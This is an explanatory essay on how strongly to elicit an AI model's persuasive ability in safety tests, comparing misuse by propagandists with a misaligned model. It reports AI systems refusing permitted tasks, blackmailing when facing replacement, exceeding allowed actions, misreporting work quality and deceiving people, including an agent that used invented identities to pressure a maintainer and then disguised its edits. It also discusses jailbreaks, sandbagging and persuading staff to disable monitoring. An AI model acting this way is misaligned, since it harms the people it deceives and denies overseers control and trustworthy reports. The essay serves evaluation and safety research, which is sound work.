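# How hard to push an AI model when testing its persuasion: misuse and misalignment compared

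## Persuasion tests, refusals and the two threat models

Persuasion tests measure how far a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can change what people believe or do. In the usual test, the model talks with paid volunteers. Developers and government institutes run these tests to judge whether a model could do serious harm by talking to people, and whether it needs extra safeguards. The results depend heavily on how the tester sets up the model. The same model may refuse to argue for a position, argue for it competently once someone rewords the request, and argue better still after further training. Researchers call bringing out a model's full ability *elicitation*. How much elicitation a test needs depends on the harm the tester wants to rule out, and may differ depending on whether the tester is worried about propagandists using the model or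 about the model itself.

### How a persuasion test works

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used the standard design with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue on a percentage scale, talked with a model that the researchers had told to argue for one side, then rated the same statements again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group also gave ratings but had no persuasive conversation. The effect was the difference between the two groups' average final opinions, in percentage points. When the models had no instruction beyond "Be as persuasive as you can", the effect was 8.34 points.

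The control group is needed because people's answers can change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as having second thoughts or guessing what the researcher hopes to see. What the control group does also determines what the test measures. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a persuasive conversation with no conversation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave their control participants cards with one-sided arguments to read, so their figures measure what talking to a model adds to reading. Results from the two designs are therefore not directly comparable.

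Akbulut and colleagues define persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Manipulation is the part of persuasion that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, contrasts a model that offers facts for a healthcare decision with one that uses fear to push the person into a bad decision. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, instead treat persuasion as one kind of manipulation, alongside deception and incentives such as bribes and threats. Akbulut and colleagues' broad sense of persuasion fits the tests better, because before-and-after ratings measure whether someone changed their mind but not how they were persuaded.

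*Efficacy* is how much a model changes people's beliefs or behaviour, and *propensity* is how often it tries to persuade or manipulate under given instructions. A model may try every time without convincing anyone, or try rarely but be very persuasive when it does. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measured only propensity. A second model played the person to be persuaded, and an evaluator model labelled each reply as an attempt, a refusal or neither. Tests with human participants aim to measure efficacy, but their results also depend on propensity, because a model that does not try to persuade will not succeed.

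### Misuse and misalignment

A *threat model* describes who or what causes a harm, by what means and with what access. In *misuse*, a person causes the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misuse as a user intentionally using an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.

Suppose a government pays a marketing firm to weaken support for a defence treaty in a neighbouring country. The firm opens thousands of social media accounts and has a model run them. The model starts conversations, finds out what each person cares about, and tailors its arguments to that. The firm's staff write the prompts, keep the ones that work, and try another model if the first one refuses. Shah and colleagues expect AI to help such a campaign by making political persuasion cheaper or better, and by holding many targeted conversations at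 once without tiring.

In cases of *misalignment*, the model itself pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Dassanayake and colleagues describe a hypothetical case inside an AI company, where a model used for safety research earns the staff's trust by being useful. It then requests wider access to the company's systems, saying this would speed up the safety work. When researchers hesitate to switch off the monitoring, it argues that every day of delay may cause suffering they could have prevented. Some of them begin to advocate for it. Eventually someone gives it access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, and it can then alter them or copy itself to a server elsewhere. Dassanayake and colleagues thought the models of 2025 were unlikely to be capable of an advanced attack of this kind, and reported that nobody had yet tested a model on one.

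The marketing firm wants a small average shift across a large public, which is close to what the standard test measures. The misaligned model has to persuade a few particular people who know the subject well and have dealt with the model for months, and persuading just one of them may be enough. An average shift on a political question is at best a proxy for that. The firm's staff also have to get the model to cooperate, whereas nobody at the company in the misalignment story has asked the model to persuade anyone, so there is no request for it to refuse.

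### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A controlled experiment can show that a model is able to change minds, but if the model fails, it may lack the ability or the tester may have failed to bring it out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that a test gives a *lower bound* on what a model can do. In their best example, from hacking, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of the flaws of a certain type in one set of security tasks. Another team then gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, and it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

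A safety decision needs an upper bound on the model's persuasiveness. A developer who wants to release a model without extra safeguards has to be able to say that it *cannot* shift opinion by more than some amount. Dassanayake and colleagues call this an inability argument, and give as an example standard 99 percent confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1 percent of the time on each manipulation task. Recruiting more participants does not turn a lower bound into an upper one. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to rely on facts and evidence, and the effect rose from 8.34 points to 10.60. More participants under the plain prompt would have made the 8.34 estimate more precise without showing that a different prompt could raise the effect to 10.60.

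Barnett and Thiergart go further, arguing that tests cannot establish upper bounds at all because there is no principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. Taken strictly, this would rule out every inability argument. But they allow that for misuse an evaluator need only consider the abilities that humans can elicit. This leaves room for a more modest upper bound, a level of ability that one can trust the model not to exceed *in the situation of concern*. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) similarly requires testers to elicit abilities as fully as the risk model calls for. A bound on what an ordinary customer can get out of a chatbot might then hold, even if a bound on what the same model could do after months of retraining would not.

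### Five levels of elicitation

Elicitation comes in degrees. Five levels cover most of what testers do.

| Elicitation level | What the tester does | What this removes or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Default use | Gives the model an ordinary task and watches whether it steers the person | Nothing: the model has all its safety training and no instruction to persuade |
| Instructed persuasion | Tells the model to argue for a set position, perhaps with a suggested strategy | Adds a persuasive goal and leaves refusals in place |
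| Jailbreak | Words the input so that the model does what its developer trained it to refuse | Removes some refusals, as long as the trick works |
| Refusal-free variant | Tests a version that follows instructions without safety refusals, often called "helpful-only" | Removes refusals from the model itself and adds no persuasive skill |
| Persuasion training | Trains the model further and rewards it for changing people's minds | Adds skill that the model did not have or did not use |

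Most published experiments with human participants instruct the model to persuade. Dassanayake and colleagues recommend going further, because developers usually train manipulative behaviour out of a model before release. They suggest using a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, training the model further, or jailbreaking it.

The levels are ordered by how deeply the tester intervenes, and the measured effect does not necessarily rise at every step. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that some jailbreaks make a model less capable, so a jailbroken model may argue more often but less well. The names used in the literature also do not always match the levels. For example, the "jailbreak-tuning" that Kowal and colleagues used on GPT-4o retrains the model through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service and produces a refusal-free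 variant. On five kinds of plainly harmful topic, GPT-4o refused between 9 and 39 percent of the time before the retraining and at most 2 percent of the time afterwards.

Access limits how far a tester can go. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) points out that companies generally keep the versions without safety training to themselves. An outside group may have to rely on jailbreaks or on whatever retraining the company sells. With an *open-weight* model, whose parameters anyone can download, a tester with the skill and the computers can use all five levels. Persuasion training can also leave the model that talks to the participant unchanged. In one method that Hackenburg and colleagues tried, a second model learned to predict which of a dozen or more candidate replies would persuade the participant most, and the participant saw only that reply.

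### How refusals bias the result

Suppose that a model refuses a share *r* of the conversations in a test. When it complies, it shifts opinion by *d* points on average. If a refusal shifts nothing, the average over all conversations is

measured effect = *r* × 0 + (1 − *r*) × *d* = (1 − *r*)*d*.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model refuses 40 percent of the time (*r* = 0.4) and moves people by 8 points when it complies (*d* = 8). The 8 points is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found with their plainest prompt. The measured effect is then 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 points. If the developer has set a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers added safeguards, at 6 points, the model passes. But a user who gets it to comply still has a model that moves people by 8 points. With these numbers, any refusal rate above 25 percent puts the model below the threshold.

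The 4.8 correctly measures what people get on average if they ask once, in the tester's words, and give up when the model refuses. It is misleading as a measure of ability. Tests of other dangers show that a model's willingness and ability can differ widely. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* compared models on questions about hazardous chemistry. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had about the same knowledge, with 70 to 75 percent of answers correct, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with 10 to 15 percent. Multiplying the two figures would make GPT-4o look more than three times as dangerous as o1, despite their similar knowledge.

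A tester who counts the refusals can divide the measured effect by the share of conversations in which the model complied (4.8 ÷ 0.6 = 8). This assumes that the refused conversations would have gone like the others, which is often untrue. Models refuse some topics far more than others, so *d* comes mostly from the topics the model was willing to discuss. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) multiplies a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions by its score on harmless ones, and warns that the product overstates the danger if the model is worse at the dangerous questions. For persuasion, the estimate could be too high, because a model might argue badly for a cause it usually refuses to support, or too low, because people might be easier to persuade on a subject they have seldom discussed.

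The assumption that a refusal leaves belief unchanged can also fail. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had GPT-4o argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. In one version of the experiment, they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It then failed to argue for the theory in 14.8 percent of conversations, and often argued against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model complied, belief rose by roughly 7.6 points, an estimate based on the share of the original effect that remained. The simple formula predicts an overall rise of 0.852 × 7.6, or about 6.5 points. The measured rise was 4.55, and the fall in belief when the model did not comply accounts for nearly all of the gap. If a model responds to a persuasion request by arguing for the opposite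 side, the formula needs a second term and becomes (1 − *r*)*d* + *rb*, where *b* is the (negative) effect of the conversations in which it did not comply.

Such a model can also make the count of refusals misleading. In a later experiment, Costello and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories. It openly declined in 15.6 percent of conversations, argued the opposite case in 62.5 percent, and did as instructed in only about a fifth. A tester who counted only the open refusals would put *r* at about 0.16.

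### Restraint short of refusal

Open refusals are easy to spot. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models word their refusals, found that 90 percent of refusals were explicit and none contained hedges. But a model can also hold back while appearing to cooperate, by hedging its claims, adding the other side's arguments for balance, or making a weak case. This lowers *d* without raising *r*, so dividing by 1 − *r* does not correct for it.

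Three different models could produce the invented 4.8-point result from earlier. The first refuses 40 percent of the time and moves people by 8 points when it complies. The second refuses 20 percent of the time and moves people by only 6 points when it complies, because it hedges. The third never refuses and can only move people by 4.8 points. Counting refusals distinguishes the first model from the other two, but it can't show that the second is holding back.

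In the conspiracy experiment, an instruction to be truthful cut GPT-4o's persuasive effect to 64 percent of what it had been without the instruction, even in the conversations where the model did argue for the theory. The researchers could remove that restraint by deleting the instruction. A habit learned in training would be harder to remove, and a tester might not know it was there.

Some forms of soft restraint can be measured. *Jagged Judges* (2026) includes a five-point scale for hedging, which runs from a direct argument with no caveats to a reply so qualified that its position is unclear. Kowal and colleagues' "neither" label covers replies that drift off the task. When told to argue for a plainly criminal act, the model Qwen3-32b often discussed the subject in general or educational terms, without refusing or persuading. Half-hearted persuasion is harder to measure. When Kowal and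 colleagues told models to persuade at varying strengths, their evaluator could usually tell an attempt from no attempt, but it did no better than chance at rating strength on a hundred-point scale.

A model may even do poor work on purpose. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some leading models answer harmful requests with material that sounds dangerous but is deliberately wrong, such as recipes for chemicals that do not exist. Every automated jailbreak judge in the study mistook these answers for real help, which made the models look more dangerous than they were, although classifiers that read the model's internal activity could detect them. In a persuasion test with human participants, the same behavior would probably make the model look less dangerous than it is. A deliberately weak argument would leave people unmoved, but the transcript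 would look like compliance, so the model would pass for a poor persuader. If the model argued weakly in order to score low on a test of its ability, it would be *sandbagging*.

More elicitation helps with all of this, up to a point. A refusal-free variant brings *r* close to zero, and persuasion training targets *d*. But a tester who goes further than anyone could in the situation of concern will report a danger that doesn't exist there, and one who doesn't go far enough will miss a real one. The marketing firm has an account, a budget and some patience, or perhaps an open-weight model and an engineer. A misaligned model needs none of these, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that it might use abilities its testers never found. The tester therefore has to decide whose access and effort the test should reproduce.

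## The case for testing what misusers can actually obtain

The harm a marketing firm can do by using a model to weaken support for a defence treaty is limited by how much of the model's persuasive skill the firm can draw out. If misuse is the worry, testers should therefore work with the same access, skill, money and time as the people who might misuse the model, and measure how far the model moves opinion under those conditions.

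Suppose two models each move people by 8 points when they comply. The firm's staff can get the first to cooperate in an afternoon, while a team of skilled testers has spent months on the second and failed. A test on refusal-free variants would give 8 points for both, although the firm can obtain that persuasion only from the first. It would also give the developer no reason to build the stronger safeguard. Asking each deployed model once and recording the refusal would be no better, because the first model would look safe even though the firm can get past its safeguard in an afternoon.

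Overestimating the danger also does harm. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk of misuse low. They warn that overly cautious tests risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. With persuasion, much of that burden would fall on customers, because people writing charity appeals or vaccination leaflets need the same skill as propagandists.

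European rules partly follow this reasoning. Developers of general-purpose AI models can sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code names four risks, including harmful manipulation, which is the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at high-stakes decision-makers. Signatories must test their safeguards under attack, and must at least match the elicitation capabilities of the misusers relevant to each scenario. Matching misusers is only the minimum, since the same appendix also calls for state-of-the-art elicitation in every case and for giving testers, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

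Google also takes safeguards into account under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for handling severe risks from its models. Staff first assess what a model could do without safeguards, then judge the risk that remains with them in place. In the second step, a high refusal rate and resistance to jailbreaks can support the conclusion that threat actors are unlikely to get round the safeguards. What a misuser can obtain depends on both the model's capabilities and the strength of its safeguards, so a tester can estimate it by measuring the two separately.

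### Routes of access

Misusers can reach a model's persuasive ability by five main routes, which call for different levels of elicitation.

| Route | Who can use it | Elicitation level that reproduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | Anyone with an account | Instructed persuasion |
| Jailbreaks | Patient or skilled users, and anyone who copies or buys a jailbreak from them | Jailbreak |
| Fine-tuning service | Customers with a budget, training examples and some technical skill | Refusal-free variant, and persuasion training if the service allows it |
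| Open weights | Anyone with an engineer and enough computing power | Refusal-free variant and persuasion training |
| Stolen weights | Governments, capable criminal groups and insiders | Refusal-free variant and persuasion training |

A propagandist may be able to get much of what they want with ordinary prompting. A request for help building a weapon is hard to disguise, but a request for a message against a defence treaty looks like normal campaigning, and the firm making it need not mention who is paying.

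Someone with very little skill can use a jailbreak that a more skilled person found. Clymer and colleagues point out that many more people look for jailbreaks after a model is released, and that those who find and share them may not intend harm. In their example, the developer pays for reports of jailbreaks and buys them on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might spend. By the same logic, a tester should treat any jailbreak that is public or cheaply for sale as available to everyone.

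The tester also has to decide how capable the attacker is. Clymer and colleagues plan for a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A marketing firm working for a government has more money than that, and its staff persuade people for a living. Testers who are more capable than a lone novice could still be less capable than the firm, especially if they are security specialists who have never run a campaign.

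A fine-tuning service, such as the one Kowal and colleagues used on GPT-4o, lets customers retrain a model on their own examples without access to its parameters. The developer still runs the retrained model and can inspect the training examples, monitor the model's use and withdraw it. A tester concerned with ordinary customers has no reason to fine-tune a model if the developer sells no such service for it. If the developer does sell one, testing only the standard version would miss a retrained version that any paying customer might obtain.

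Someone who steals a model's weights can do everything that a user of an open-weight model can do, so the required elicitation level is the same. The open question is how likely the theft is. Google's definition of misuse covers stolen models as well as deployed ones. For a model that reaches its threshold for harmful manipulation, Google recommends security measures designed to protect against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* describes attackers of roughly that kind as about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A government's intelligence service could commit more resources. A developer that considers governments likely misusers therefore can't dismiss theft just because its security meets this standard, though a government that only wants propaganda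 might find it easier to download an open-weight model.

### What retrying gains

A misuser who meets a refusal can ask again. The invented model from earlier refuses 40 percent of the time (*r* = 0.4) and moves people by 8 points when it complies (*d* = 8). If each attempt is independent of the one before, the chance that the model refuses *n* times in a row is *r*ⁿ, and someone willing to ask *n* times can obtain

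available effect = (1 − *r*ⁿ)*d*.

With one attempt, the available effect is 4.8 points. With two, the effective refusal rate falls to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the available effect rises to about 6.7 points. With three, the refusal rate is 0.064 and the available effect is about 7.5 points. If the capability threshold is 6 points, the model passes with one attempt but fails with two.

The 7.5 is probably too high, because refusals are not independent. A model often declines to argue for something because of the topic, and it will probably decline again. Suppose the model always refuses 20 percent of requests and refuses the rest a quarter of the time, at random. Its overall refusal rate is still 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. But after three attempts the effective rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³, or about 0.21, and the available effect is 6.3 points. If the topic alone decides every refusal, the effect stays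 at 4.8 regardless of the number of attempts. A tester can find where a model falls in this range by sending each request several times, instead of measuring *r* once and raising it to a power.

An average over many topics may also be a poor guide to what a particular misuser can obtain. The marketing firm has only one topic, the treaty. If the model always refuses to argue against it, the firm gets nothing however often it asks, and if the model never refuses, the firm gets the full 8 points on its first request. So the topics in the test should resemble those that misusers would choose.

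Once the firm's staff have found a wording that the model doesn't refuse, they can reuse it in thousands of conversations. The refusal rate for the campaign then falls close to zero, however high it was while they were searching. If the wording weakens the model's arguments, as some jailbreaks do, the firm gets less than 8 points. Otherwise, the refusals have only delayed the campaign.

### Bans, monitoring and the price of evasion

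Each refused request may also draw attention to the misuser's account. Suppose, in the case with independent attempts, that each refusal carries a one-in-five chance that the developer closes the account and the misuser gives up. The chance of getting a compliant answer within three attempts falls from 93.6 percent to about 85 percent, and the available effect falls from 7.5 points to 6.8. The reduction is modest because most requests succeed early. If the model refused 90 percent of the time, a misuser would need many more attempts, and each one would add to the risk of a ban.

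Monitoring can also limit the damage after the model has complied. The harm from a propaganda campaign depends on how many people it reaches and how much it changes each person's views. If the firm plans 10,000 conversations, but the developer spots the pattern and shuts the firm's accounts after 500, the campaign reaches a twentieth of its intended audience. A standard persuasion test would not capture this reduction, because it measures only the effect of conversations that take place.

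Misusers can open new accounts, so a ban is seldom final. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose measuring safeguards by how long attackers need to get past them. A red team, meaning people paid to attack the system, tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests. Banning the team's accounts would interrupt the search for weaknesses, so the developer tells the attackers when they would have been banned and adds a penalty to the time they have spent. A second red team determines the size of the penalty by finding how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open another account.

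The result is a curve, *E*(*n*), for the extra time that a misuser needs to get *n* requests answered despite the safeguards. If the misuser would otherwise get through *Q* requests a day, then

time needed = *n*/*Q* + *E*(*n*).

Suppose the treaty campaign needs 2,000 answered requests and the firm can make 100 a day. Without safeguards, the work takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, the work takes 60, and a firm with six weeks before the parliamentary vote will finish too late. Clymer and colleagues combine this delay with estimates of how long different misusers would be willing to persist to calculate the expected harm. They call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. But a red team can measure the time needed to evade a safeguard, and that time bears more directly on the firm's decision than a refusal rate does.

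They also admit that such an argument is hard to make where a small number of requests can cause great harm. The persuasion risks in the European code differ in this respect. Changing the views of a large population takes a great many conversations, so monitoring has time to work and delays add up. Persuading one minister might take a dozen well-prepared messages. A tester assessing the second risk should give far less credit to bans and monitoring, even if the model and its safeguards are the same.

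### When anyone can download the model

Bans, monitoring and repairs to safeguards all depend on the developer running the model on its own machines. Publishing the weights ends that control. Google states that releasing a model's weights may allow others to remove any safeguards trained into it or deployed with it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A developer can repair or withdraw a closed model if users find a serious weakness, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

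Anyone able to retrain an open-weight model can therefore remove its refusals. If the developer of the invented model published its weights, the relevant figure would rise from 4.8 or 7.5 points to the full 8, plus whatever persuasion training could add. Testing what misusers can obtain would then require at least a refusal-free variant, because a determined propagandist would have no need to use the version that refuses.

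Many people who can download an open-weight model lack the hardware to run the strongest ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the weights of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and that one recommended setup uses 64 or more specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leading model on a general index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A government contractor can rent the larger machines, but a lone activist with one good graphics card has to use either a much weaker model or a company-hosted copy, with whatever restrictions the company imposes.

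Open-weight models also give misusers an alternative when a closed model keeps refusing. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured their lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had already reached, while the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores sooner with models that they keep private, so open-weight models could be further behind the most capable systems.

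Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a lag of about 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete.

None of these figures comes from an experiment on persuading people, and the lag varies by ability. On hacking, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were about four months behind on short, separate tasks and about seven months behind on long attacks against simulated networks. Even for the same kind of ability, the measured lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis written after January 2025, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private questions and only 4 to 6 months on public ones.

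The lag in persuasion could be longer than three months, because long conversations with a sceptical stranger may demand abilities that general indexes barely measure, and open-weight models might be further behind on those. It could also be shorter, because persuasiveness depends partly on instructions and further training, and anyone can give an open-weight model both. A model's willingness to comply matters too. Suppose an older open-weight model moves people by only 7 points but never refuses. It would serve the firm better than the invented closed model does on the first attempt (4.8 points), though slightly worse than the closed model does after three independent attempts (7.5 points). A propagandist might therefore reasonably prefer the less capable model. How much that should reduce a developer's concern about its own closed model depends on its capability thresholds.

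### Attackers who improve after release

A test that matches what attackers can do on the day of release may not match it six months later. People discover better prompts, build better tools and publish better training methods, so the model's measured ability rises without any change to the model. Persuasive ability could jump as hacking ability does in Barnett and Thiergart's example.

Google acknowledges a related difficulty in its framework, noting that others may put significantly more effort into eliciting a model's capabilities than Google puts into assessing the risk, so evaluations must be conservative. The warning comes from a passage about thresholds for machine learning research, not persuasion, and Google adds that it doesn't expect other groups to outdo its own efforts in that research. That exception rests on Google being an AI company, which puts more work into AI research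 than almost anyone. Political consultancies and propaganda ministries may put more work into persuasion than Google does, so the general warning seems to apply there in full.

In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Joshua Clymer, also the safeguards study's lead author, addresses this problem by asking developers to replace each untrusted person in a risk scenario with a *bounding adversary*, someone at least as dangerous. If the bounding adversary can't get a harmful result out of the model, the real attacker presumably can't either. To check that the stand-in is dangerous enough, developers compare the labour and skills of the two. In Clymer's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists, and each is likely to be more skilled than any of them. For the treaty campaign, the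 equivalent would be a team with more experienced campaigners than the marketing firm, at least as much technical skill, and as many weeks to work.

Clymer concedes that a developer probably can't produce a bounding adversary for "the entirety of the ML [machine learning] research community." Thousands of researchers working for years will find methods that no red team would think of.

He answers that a red team only has to outdo the attackers, not all of those researchers. When researchers publish a better method, the red team can read about it as soon as a lone terrorist can, so it stays ahead. This works well against people who depend on published methods, but less well against a government that does its own research on persuasion and keeps the results secret. Such a government is one of the more likely misusers of a model for propaganda.

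The red team's advantage also has to last, so Clymer proposes forecasting and repeated testing. A developer can forecast how much elicitation will improve and leave a safety margin. If the threshold is 6 points and a red team obtains 5, the effect can grow by 20 percent before it reaches the threshold. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, the prompt to rely on facts and evidence alone raised the effect by 27 percent. Developers have little history on which to base such forecasts, so the margin would need to be generous.

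Repeated testing relies less on foresight. The developer treats the deployment as a series of short periods, tests the model against the methods available in each, and tests again as methods improve. Under Clymer and colleagues' plan, the red team keeps searching for as long as the model is in use, and the developer commits to fixing or restricting the model within a month of seeing the risk approach its limit. In one simulation with example numbers, the risk crossed that limit three months after a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard appeared, so a month was fast enough. They note that some harms would arrive too quickly for this. Harm in the last weeks before an election might be one such case.

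Persuasion tests are slow to repeat because they need human participants. The European code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is about as long as the whole month Clymer and colleagues allow for fixing problems. A developer could save time by repeating only part of the work. Checking whether the red team can still get the model to comply requires no participants, so the developer could do that continuously. It could run a new experiment on how persuasive the model is only when somebody finds a better way to prompt or equip it.

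Repeated testing helps only if the developer can act on what it finds. Clymer explicitly requires that the software remain secure on the developer's servers. A closed model with good security meets this condition, so a test matched to today's attackers can give a usable upper bound for the next few months. Models with stolen or open weights do not meet it. A developer about to publish a model has only the forecast to rely on. The most direct way to make one is to do in advance what later users are likely to do, by removing the refusals, training the model to persuade and measuring the effect, and then to add a margin for methods not yet invented.

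## The case for testing what a misaligned model could do unrestrained

The marketing firm's access, skill and patience limit how much persuasion it can get out of a model. Those limits don't apply to a misaligned model at work inside an AI company, which talks to the staff every day and doesn't need anyone to get it to cooperate. When misalignment is the worry, there is an argument for disregarding refusals and measuring everything the model could do:

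1. A refusal is a response to a request that the model judges harmful.
2. A misaligned model that persuades people for its own ends acts without such a request.
3. Its refusal rate therefore puts no limit on how much it persuades.
4. A jailbreak is a way past refusals, so a shortage of working jailbreaks puts no limit on it either.

The refusal rate *r* drops out of the earlier formula for the measured effect, (1 − *r*)*d*, leaving *d*. The hypothetical model would count as an 8-point model even if it refused every request and months of attacks had produced no jailbreaks.

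### Persuasion that nobody requested

A language model produces text only in response to input, so even a misaligned model is always responding to some request. But the request can be harmless. In the scenario Dassanayake and colleagues describe, a researcher might ask the model whether a monitoring tool is worth the delays it causes. A model trying to reduce monitoring could reply with a slanted case for switching the tool off, and nothing in the question would trigger a refusal. A tester who asks the same model to manipulate a researcher into disabling the monitoring learns how it responds to a request that nobody at the company would make.

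In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that an AI agent had tried to persuade real people without being asked to. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff had set seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, with internet access and the developers' hacking filters switched off. One agent, running Anthropic's model Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task.

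The agent was still working towards a goal its testers had set, and only its method was unintended. A hidden aim of its own would be a further step, but the second premise requires only that a model set out to persuade someone without being asked to, as this agent did.

It is harder to say how often models do so. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and not all of them involved deceiving people. They occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. The rate for Mythos 5 is about a fifth, but the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, although agents also broke the rules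 in some runs with a correct prompt. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

A high refusal rate might slow down a misaligned model that hands some of its work to other copies of itself. If it asked them to draft forty tailored messages, for example, a copy could refuse. But in the AISI incident, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and some later agents followed its instructions. A model could also word its requests as innocently as the marketing firm does, or write the forty messages itself.

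Some safeguards, such as a filter that checks every reply and blocks manipulative ones, would apply to a misaligned model as much as to a propagandist using one. But manipulation is hard to recognise. Dassanayake and colleagues point out that an attempt to steer a decision may look just like helpful assistance, and may consist of many small exchanges, none of them suspicious alone. A company with a filter that works can count it when estimating how likely it is to catch the model, but the filter does not make the model any less persuasive.

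### When safety training changes more than refusals

Safety training that uses thousands of examples to teach a model to refuse requests to manipulate people may also make it generally disinclined to manipulate them, even when nobody has asked it to. If so, the third premise is too strong, and a high refusal rate would be some indirect evidence that the model is safe to work with.

This may well be true of some models. But it is a fact about propensity, and a company that wants to rely on it should do so in the right part of its estimate. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, discuss models that pursue misaligned goals covertly and strategically, which they call scheming. They split the risk into three factors:

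P(harm) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(harm, if it schemes).

A real disinclination to manipulate lowers the middle factor. A persuasion test informs the last factor, because it helps show what would happen if the model did try to manipulate someone. If the tester leaves the disinclination in place during the test, it lowers both factors.

Suppose a company is sure that its model can scheme and thinks there is a 2 percent chance that it will. If the model tried its best, it would talk a member of staff into something harmful 20 percent of the time. The risk is then 0.02 × 0.20, or 0.4 percent. But if the company tests the ordinary version of the model, which refuses or holds back so often that it succeeds only 1 percent of the time, it will calculate the risk as 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.02 percent. That is a twentieth of the correct figure, because the company has counted the model's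 reluctance twice, as a reason why it won't try and as a reason why it would fail.

The middle factor is also the one researchers know least about. Balesni and colleagues include it in their formula but consider the science too young for a safety argument to rest mainly on that factor. Dassanayake and colleagues take much the same view of arguments that a model is trustworthy. In their example, good behaviour in a staged temptation is weak evidence if the model can tell that the temptation is staged.

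Some evidence suggests that a model can behave well in one setting and badly in another. Dassanayake and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which models trained on user feedback learned to manipulate vulnerable users into giving good ratings, while behaving properly with everyone else. A refusal test would probably have missed this, because the models would have manipulated only testers who resembled the vulnerable users. Dassanayake and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84 percent of simulated scenarios in which it faced replacement. The scenarios were artificial, and blackmail works by threat rather than argument, but safety training had not removed the behaviour.

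Mythos 5 shows a similar mixture. Anthropic found that it sometimes refused permitted tasks because it judged them unethical, and at other times got round restrictions to reach its goal, according to *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, an article in the Japanese trade publication ITmedia. It also misled users and evaluators about the quality of its work. Anthropic designed these controlled tests to bring out dangerous tendencies, so they are weak evidence of how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. But they show that the same model can refuse tasks readily and still deceive people.

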